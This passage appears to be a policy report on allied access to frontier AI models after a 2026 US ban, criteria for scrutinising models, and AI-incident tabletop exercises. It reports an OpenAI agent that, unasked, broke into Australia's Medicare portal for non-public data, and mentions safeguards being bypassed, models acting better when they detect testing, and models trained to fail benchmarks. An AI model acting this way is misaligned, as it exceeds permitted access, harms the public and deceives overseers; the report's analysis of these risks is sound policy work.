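Fable was no substitute for Mythos in cyber defence, even though the two share the same underlying model. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block requests that might be defensive but could also help an attacker, such as searching for vulnerabilities. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, which it says stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. A weaker model answers the blocked requests. Government programmers could use Fable for much ordinary work, but its safeguards would often have blocked specialists looking for unknown flaws.

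| Government | Known special access before 12 June | At the Sydney meeting | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Mythos preview for security agencies | Fable 5; return of Mythos unconfirmed | Fable 5.2; Mythos unconfirmed |
| Canada | Glasswing membership for the government | Fable 5; return of Mythos unconfirmed | Fable 5.2; Mythos unconfirmed |
| United Kingdom | Tests of Fable 5's safeguards before launch | Fable 5; Mythos unconfirmed | Fable 5.2; tests of OpenAI's models with safeguards off |
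| New Zealand | None announced | Fable 5; Mythos unconfirmed | Fable 5.2; Mythos unconfirmed |

Australia's loss of access is the best documented. Its agencies had used the Mythos preview for only a week or two before the ban, and in early July Information Age reported that they had not got Mythos back. It is unclear whether they lost the preview or only the chance to move to Mythos 5, because Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. The Canadian government joined Glasswing just over a week before the ban, according to BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*, and Canadians got Fable back on 1 July.

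None of the four governments appears to have announced that its agencies had regained access to Mythos, either by the Sydney meeting or since. They may have had it in secret, since intelligence agencies seldom disclose their tools. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so even an agency that regained Mythos 5 in the summer would have needed another upgrade to have the latest version.

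The clearest current evidence of special access comes from Britain. The AI Security Institute's December tests used OpenAI's models with their safeguards off, an option ordinary customers don't have. This shows that an allied government can get a less restricted version of an American model for research, but it doesn't show that British agencies or companies can use one to protect their own networks.

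New Zealand's cyber agency advises organisations to use AI models to scan for vulnerabilities and fix flawed code. Organisations can do this with commercially available models, but the advice does not show that the agency itself has access to better ones.

### Three meanings of "timely access"

The commitment published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs does not state who will get access to frontier models, who will provide it or when. It could mean at least three things, each needing different arrangements.

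Ministers may want their experts to test models before release. A developer would then have to give allied governments the model and its safeguards early enough for them to find problems and for the developer to fix them. The governments would need skilled testers and secure computers, and the US government would have to agree not to treat those testers as foreigners barred from access. Anthropic has promised "designated government partners" this kind of early access, with help from its technical staff, but it made the promise in a passage about the US government. Under a June executive order, the United States asks companies to provide models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. If an ally got access only a day before launch, it would not have time for a serious test.

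The second possibility is that government agencies would use the models to protect their own systems. They would need a version with fewer safeguards, like Mythos, and continuing access to its successors. They would also need to give it sensitive code, which may be difficult. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and a defence ministry might not want a foreign company to hold its networks' source code at all. The ministry would have to negotiate an exemption or run the model on computers that it controls. In this case, "timely" might mean getting access no later than the equivalent American agency does.

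The third possibility is that power companies, banks, hospitals and software makers would get access. The ministers made the commitment in a sentence about industry, and the word "enabling" may suggest they had users outside government in mind. Someone would have to choose these users, check who they are and cut off any that misuse the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality, which would be awkward for a multinational bank whose security team works in six countries. Access is timely for these users if they have time to fix their systems before attackers get a similar model.

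Industry users would also need enough people to make the repairs. The researchers Yaron Dinkin and Eyal Kraft wrote on Epp's website that they had reported 15 critical flaws to eight software makers and that one of the flaws was patched. xm4ch1ne estimates that organisations take about 55 days on average to fix a flaw, assuming no improvement in 2026. A hospital with a long list of unrepaired flaws would gain little from a model that found more. It might gain more from a model that could write and test the repairs, if the hospital's suppliers allowed changes to their software.

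All three depend on a US decision that the other ministers cannot make. Mullin, who represented the United States in Sydney, runs the Department of Homeland Security, but the Commerce Department controlled the exports. His support might help allies get access, but he could not guarantee it without Lutnick's cooperation.

The most natural explanation for the commitment is that the allies wanted to avoid a repeat of the 12 June ban, but this is an inference. The ministers had not mentioned access to models in the previous three years' communiqués, but did in the first one after the ban. However, neither they nor Burke mentioned the ban in their public statements. Allies had also been asking since April who could use Mythos, so officials might have wanted the commitment even without the ban.

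### Should the United States share its best models?

The United States has a reasonable case for restricting some models. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Every new organisation with access adds accounts that a spy could steal or an employee could misuse. Defenders also benefit from a head start, which is why Glasswing exists. It makes sense to begin with a small group of organisations that run important systems and add others gradually.

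The order of 12 June was a poor way to do this. It treated a British cyber defender and a Chinese hacker alike, but left an American criminal free to use Fable. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, who was baffled that the government would sell advanced chips to China but ban Britain from using the models. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic, arguing that a company that keeps comparing its product to a weapon should expect a government to believe it. He also pointed out that American attempts to restrict encryption software in the 1990s had largely failed.

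The United States also uses some restrictions to bargain with allies. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes an administration that judges allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race, rather than by shared values. The government has more leverage if it can withdraw access, which gives it a reason not to sign the kind of firm agreement allies want.

The allies' best argument is that the five countries depend on much of the same software. If Australian specialists find a flaw in a common operating system and report it, American users also get the fix. The US government also benefits when allied experts test American models, as the British institute did with Fable's safeguards before launch. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allies and their safety institutes weakens the evidence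 and cooperation governments would need in a shared crisis, such as a global financial crash.

US companies can find flaws in common software, such as browsers and operating systems, and send the repairs to everyone. They can't do the same for software that a foreign tax office or hospital wrote for its own use, because they don't have permission to examine the code and have little reason to ask for it. The allies therefore have a stronger claim to use the models on their own systems than on software that Glasswing partners are already checking.

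Other politicians and experts think the allies should rely less on American models. Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University told Information Age that access to overseas models "is not the same as AI sovereignty" and that Australia should build local capability. Carns wanted Britain to develop its own advanced tools, and Carney said Canada should "build out and diversify". A model that a country owns and runs on its own computers would keep working whatever the US Commerce Department decided.

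Matching Mythos would be extremely expensive, and a model that arrived a year late would no longer be at the frontier. Using several suppliers is cheaper but offers only partial protection. While the European Commission waited for Mythos, it had GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI, which is also American. The Japanese company Sakana AI sells a system that switches between publicly available models, and claims it provides frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". But according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the system relies on the work of American laboratories, so a broader US ban could still weaken it.

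A more realistic aim would be for each of the four governments to keep an open model in reserve, running on computers in its own country. Some of the best open models are Chinese, and security agencies would need to examine them carefully or use a weaker alternative. But Anthropic's tests suggest that routine defensive work doesn't require the best model, since every model it tried could reproduce the one attack demonstration in the Amazon report. A reserve model could do this work during another shutdown, although it would not find the flaws that only a model like Mythos can find.

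Even if the allies built a reserve, they would still need an agreement with the United States. They could ask for notice before any future ban, an exemption for named agencies and a deadline for reviewing each restriction. In June they had none of these. Anthropic, which had to carry out the order, learned of it only on the day it took effect.

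## Choosing which AI models to scrutinise and rehearsing for an AI emergency

The ministers also discussed which characteristics of an AI model "may require additional government scrutiny". In the text published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs, they do not list these characteristics or explain what the scrutiny would involve. Such scrutiny could mean a test before release, a duty to report accidents or a power to block a model.

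In June, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's developer, OpenAI, had recorded the break-in by 12 August, almost two weeks before the ministers met, but did not tell Australia until 10 September. Burke therefore hosted the talks about risky models without knowing about the break-in.

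### Six possible criteria

Six characteristics are plausible candidates, and they differ a lot in who can measure them before release.

| Characteristic | How to measure it | Who can measure it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Add up the operations used to train the model | The developer; outsiders can only estimate |
| Ability in cyberattack or weapons work | Set the model to attack a simulated network, or give it harmless problems like those a weapon maker faces | The developer, and any institute it gives access |
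| Strength of safeguards | Have experts try to get round them, and record how long they take | The developer, and any institute it gives access |
| Open release of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Ask whether the public will be able to download them | Anyone the developer tells |
| Autonomy | Set long tasks, and see how far the model gets alone and whether it stays within its instructions | The developer, and an institute with enough time and computers |
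| Scale of use | Count the users and the products built on the model | Nobody; the developer can only forecast |

### A compute rule and the model it misses

Training compute is the easiest of the six to write into law, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. For a language model, a rough formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter.

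In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A rule for models above 10²⁶ operations would exclude this model, which is below the threshold by a factor of about four, even if tests showed it was very dangerous. The same rule could cover a bigger model that is much less dangerous.

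| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Simulated attacks completed | 9 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |
| Covered by a 10²⁶ rule? | No | Yes |

The smaller model's developer may have improved it without cheating, by using better data, training it heavily on computer code or having it learn from a stronger model's answers. The formula also leaves out later training, in which a model practises tasks by trial and error, and the computing power customers use to run it. A customer who runs a thousand copies for a week may achieve something that one copy could not, although the training compute is the same.

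Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk, would catch both models along with many harmless ones. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, about what the smaller model used.

Compute is still useful as a first filter for identifying the developers who ought to test their models, but governments can't use it to determine which of those models are dangerous.

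### Where the other criteria fail

Tests of a model's abilities indicate its danger more directly than compute does. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark is a "sturdier foundation for model review" than President Biden's 2023 order, which relied mainly on compute. That is right in principle, but a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that AI companies concede that many of their tests are harmless stand-ins for real tasks. Results also depend on the scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used custom scaffolding and a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Testing the same model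 in an ordinary chat window would probably have underestimated what it could do.

Testing AI models for weapons knowledge is also difficult because the people who know what a real weapon requires mostly work for governments and cannot publish what they know. A developer can ask a model hard questions about biology or chemistry, but may not know which answers would help someone build a weapon.

Testers can't prove that a safeguard is strong, even if they find no weakness, because somebody else may think of a trick they missed. British officials tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Amazon researchers still found a way round them. Safeguards can also differ between versions of a model. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one without the usual protections of a public model, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so a good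 rating for the public version would not have shown how the agent would behave.

That agent's behaviour is also the best reason to look at autonomy. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to Medicare's statistics service, found a way in and retrieved both public and non-public data. Nobody had told it to hack anything. A tester who checks only whether a model will attack on request would miss this risk. A better test is to give the model a dull task with a forbidden shortcut and see whether it takes the shortcut, although some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

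It is easy to check whether a model has been openly released. A company can repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded, and those people can strip out its safeguards. But open release alone is a poor sign of danger, since most open models are much weaker than the frontier ones and many people use them for ordinary research and business. The five governments also have no way to demand an early look at a model from a Chinese company. RUSI notes that some open models are closing in on the frontier in cyber tests, and that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

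The number of users matters most for harms that reach many people, such as bad medical advice. But governments learn that number only after a model's release, and even a model with no customers, such as the Medicare agent, can do serious damage.

A sensible scheme would therefore combine criteria, for example by using compute or company size to decide who must test and the test results to decide which models get close attention. It should also apply before a company uses a model internally. The incident happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), so a check shortly before release would have come too late.

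### What the five governments use now

None of the five countries has published a full set of criteria for deciding which models are dangerous. The United States keeps its threshold secret, and Australia has not yet written the law it promised.

| Government | What brings a model or developer under scrutiny | Can the government insist? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Officially voluntary |
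| California and New York | Mainly training compute and the developer's revenue | Yes, on safety plans and incident reports |
| United Kingdom | Its institute's choice, with the developer's cooperation | No general power |
| Canada | Its institute's choice, with the developer's cooperation | No general power |
| Australia | Undecided; legislation due in 2027 | Planned |
| New Zealand | Nothing announced | No |

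#### The US executive order

President Trump signed the American order on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, but the final version allows 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, based on a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The developer and the government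 then choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

The benchmark measures only cyber ability. A model that was excellent at designing biological weapons but poor at hacking would fall outside the definition, as would an agent that ignored its instructions but had modest technical skill. Other parts of the US government may test for these risks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs a scheme, also voluntary, to evaluate models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank.

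Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, three weeks before the Sydney meeting. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

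The biggest unknown for the other four governments is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. Mullin may have known the answer in Sydney, because his Department of Homeland Security was one of the bodies responsible for designing the framework.

The order may also help to explain the communiqué, in which the ministers promised timely access to frontier models "to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security". Under the order, trusted partners get early access "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The wording is so close that the negotiators probably borrowed it from the order. If they did, "timely access" may mean access for organisations that the US government has helped to choose, which is less than the allies might want.

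The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". The text of the order doesn't support that description, but the events of June do, because a company that has watched the government force a competitor to switch off its newest models without warning has a strong reason to volunteer.

#### State laws

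American states have gone further than the federal government in imposing duties. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later training as well as the first run, unlike the formula above. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish their safety frameworks. All developers covered by the law have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

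These laws depend on developers to test their own models and report the results honestly. They may also not last, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

#### Britain, Canada and New Zealand

Britain and Canada each have a public institute that studies frontier models. Britain's is better known for testing, and its December results on OpenAI's models show that it can get unusually deep access when a company agrees.

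On 13 October the UK and Canada renewed a partnership they first announced in May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them, work on compatible security standards, and share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels where appropriate. On joint testing, they promised only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities". The agreement does not define a dangerous model or give either institute a right to examine one. It does name the bodies that will do the work, which the ministers in Sydney did not.

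New Zealand has said the least. In its frontier AI guidance, the country's NCSC tells organisations to replace old technology and review their plans for cyber incidents. This is sound advice for network managers, but the guidance contains no criteria for judging a model. New Zealand does not appear to have its own testing institute, so it would probably have to rely on its partners' results.

#### Australia's change of course

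In April 2026, the Australian government planned to keep "established laws" as the foundation for dealing with AI risks, according to its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026). By the second day of the ministers' meeting, it was planning new AI laws, but these were for large data centres. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026) describes minimum requirements covering energy, water and land use, which would not have applied to the Medicare agent.

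The government changed its plan because of the breach. On 10 November it announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly". Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

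The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. One is to consider criminal law reforms, possibly including a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm. Burke said there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded".

This is the firmest plan any of the five national governments has announced, but it leaves open the ministers' question of which models the rules will cover, as well as how many hours "rapidly" means. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models. Without good testers, a regulator would have to rely on the developer's claims for most things.

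### Secret or published criteria

The United States has good reasons to keep some of its benchmark secret. A test of advanced hacking may contain real attack methods that would help attackers if published. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would raise scores without improving real ability, or train a model to fail them and so avoid scrutiny. Publishing a precise threshold would show hostile states which abilities American intelligence considers decisive.

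The case for publishing the criteria is that secrecy can lead to unfairness and error. If the criteria are secret, a company may not know that its model is covered until it asks, and nobody outside the government can check whether it treats two companies alike. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, described the June approvals as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly criticised case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Officials finished the framework after these criticisms and may have fixed some of the problems, but outsiders cannot tell.

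RUSI contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, which gives regulators published powers to request information and evaluate models. The European approach also has gaps. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give independent evaluators "appropriate access", but the code does not define that term.

Governments could keep the test questions secret and publish nearly everything else, as examination boards do. Developers would then know which kinds of ability count, who decides, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on "institutional faith". The same applies to a government's verdict on a model, so security-cleared experts from an allied country could check the secret questions.

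### Common or national criteria

A common standard would let a developer run one set of tests instead of five, and New Zealand would benefit from expertise it could not afford alone. It would also make it harder for a company to release a risky model first in whichever country scrutinised it least. RUSI adds that without shared standards, each company has to negotiate its own terms and is easier for a government to pressure.

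National criteria are quicker to change and let one country act without persuading four others. If all five countries used the same flawed test, a dangerous model that passed it in one would pass in all of them, whereas a second institute with a different test might catch it. Because American companies build most of the frontier models, a common standard could also easily become the NSA's standard, adopted by the other four countries.

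The governments would probably do better to share methods and results but each make their own decisions. Britain and Canada are moving in this direction. The United States could join them only if it let its allies see the benchmark, or at least the scores.

### How a tabletop exercise works

The ministers reported that their countries had shared lessons from their AI tabletop exercises, but they published none of those lessons.

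To run one, organisers first decide what they want to find out, such as whether an agency can reach an AI company at night. They write a scenario and invite the people who would have to act in a real emergency. A facilitator describes the opening events, asks each person what they would do, and then adds new information at intervals. Observers record who made each decision, how long it took and which questions nobody could answer. Afterwards, the organisers list the faults and assign someone to fix each one by a deadline. The exercise may take half a day and does not involve live systems.

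A rehearsal scenario should reflect how an AI emergency differs from an ordinary cyberattack. There may be no human attacker. The company that built the model holds most of the evidence, and the model may still be running. Officials may not know at first whether they face a minor software flaw or an early sign of something much larger.

Of the five governments, only the United States appears to have published an account of its own exercises. CISA, its cyber agency, held one with AI companies in June 2024 and another that September. In January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies and officials should share information about AI incidents. The exercises are useful precedents, but they took place long before the AI agents of 2026 existed.

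Organisations need to test their response plans as well as write them, and in June the five countries' cyber agencies told them to do so in advance, according to Cyber Daily. Figures from an Australian National Audit Office audit of cyber incident management show that 82 per cent of Australian government bodies reported having an incident response plan. The auditors closely examined two agencies, including Services Australia, which runs Medicare. They rated its arrangements only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations, and two years later it faced a real test.

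### The Medicare breach as a scenario

Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament show how the time was spent. The dates below come from Information Age.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
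| 11 September | Staff find the email | 1 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator know | 4 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days. For at least some of the first 54 days, it did not know what its agent had done, which it discovered through a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. The company later told a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

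A legal deadline would have helped with the second delay but not the first. If Australia had required companies to report incidents within 72 hours of recording them, as New York soon will, OpenAI would have had to report this one by 15 August, ten days before the ministers met. Under California's 15-day limit, the deadline would have been 27 August, the day after the meeting ended.

A tabletop exercise could have shortened the nine days that the matter spent inside the government. OpenAI sent its message at 2.42 am to an inbox for public tip-offs, and described a "security vulnerability". Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep and handled it as a possible website flaw, which is what it looked like. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that Australia had tested its procedures well for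 malicious attacks but had not designed them for novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

An exercise that opens with the announcement "an AI has attacked Medicare" would skip the hardest step. A more useful exercise, like this invented one, would begin with the routine email, and the facilitator would reveal the rest gradually.

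| Time | New information | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2.40 am | An AI company emails a public inbox about a "vulnerability" | Whether anyone with authority sees it |
| Monday, 3 pm | The company's own agent, not a researcher, found and used the flaw | Who decides that this is more than a website fault |
| Tuesday, 9 am | The company cannot say whether the agent entered other systems | Who calls the company, and what they can make it do |
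| Tuesday, 11 am | A journalist asks the minister for a comment | Whether the minister already knows |
| Tuesday, noon | Canada uses the same software in a health portal | How quickly Canada gets a warning |

In September the agency's security chief alerted other technology executives on the fourth day, and the matter stayed among technical staff for some time after that. They were right to confirm the flaw and fix it, but somebody also needed the authority to treat the incident as a national problem before all the facts were known. An exercise should show whether all the participants name the same person for that role. It should also show whether that person has a deputy at weekends, because the real email arrived on a Thursday and the first checks of the flaw began the following Monday.

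The exercise should settle who calls the AI company. OpenAI offered to brief the security team at Services Australia, which was reasonable because that agency owned the website. But the government would not have learned from that briefing whether the agent had entered other agencies' systems, and OpenAI's later apology refers to Australian government "websites", in the plural. Someone acting for all the agencies needed to ask. The caller should ask the company to stop the agent, preserve its records and search for similar cases, and should know which of these the law can compel. Companies should take part in the exercise, using the phone numbers they would use in an emergency. Canberra staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, so the two sides should rehearse who makes the first public statement.

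It is unclear when Australia told its four partners about the breach. They had good reason to want to know, because the same developer's agents could reach their websites too. The PM&C review mentions comparable incidents outside Australia that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed later. The quickest way to alert allies would be to send a short warning, marked as unconfirmed, through an existing Five Eyes channel on the first day, and to send the technical details later.

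Secrecy rules could hinder warnings between the five governments. Under the American order, the government's early access to a model comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. If NSA testers saw an unreleased model break into a Canadian hospital's network, they would need to know whether they could warn Canada that afternoon or had to ask the developer first. The five governments could agree now on an exception for urgent warnings. They could then test it by sending an unannounced practice alert on a Saturday night and timing how long it takes to reach a minister in each country.
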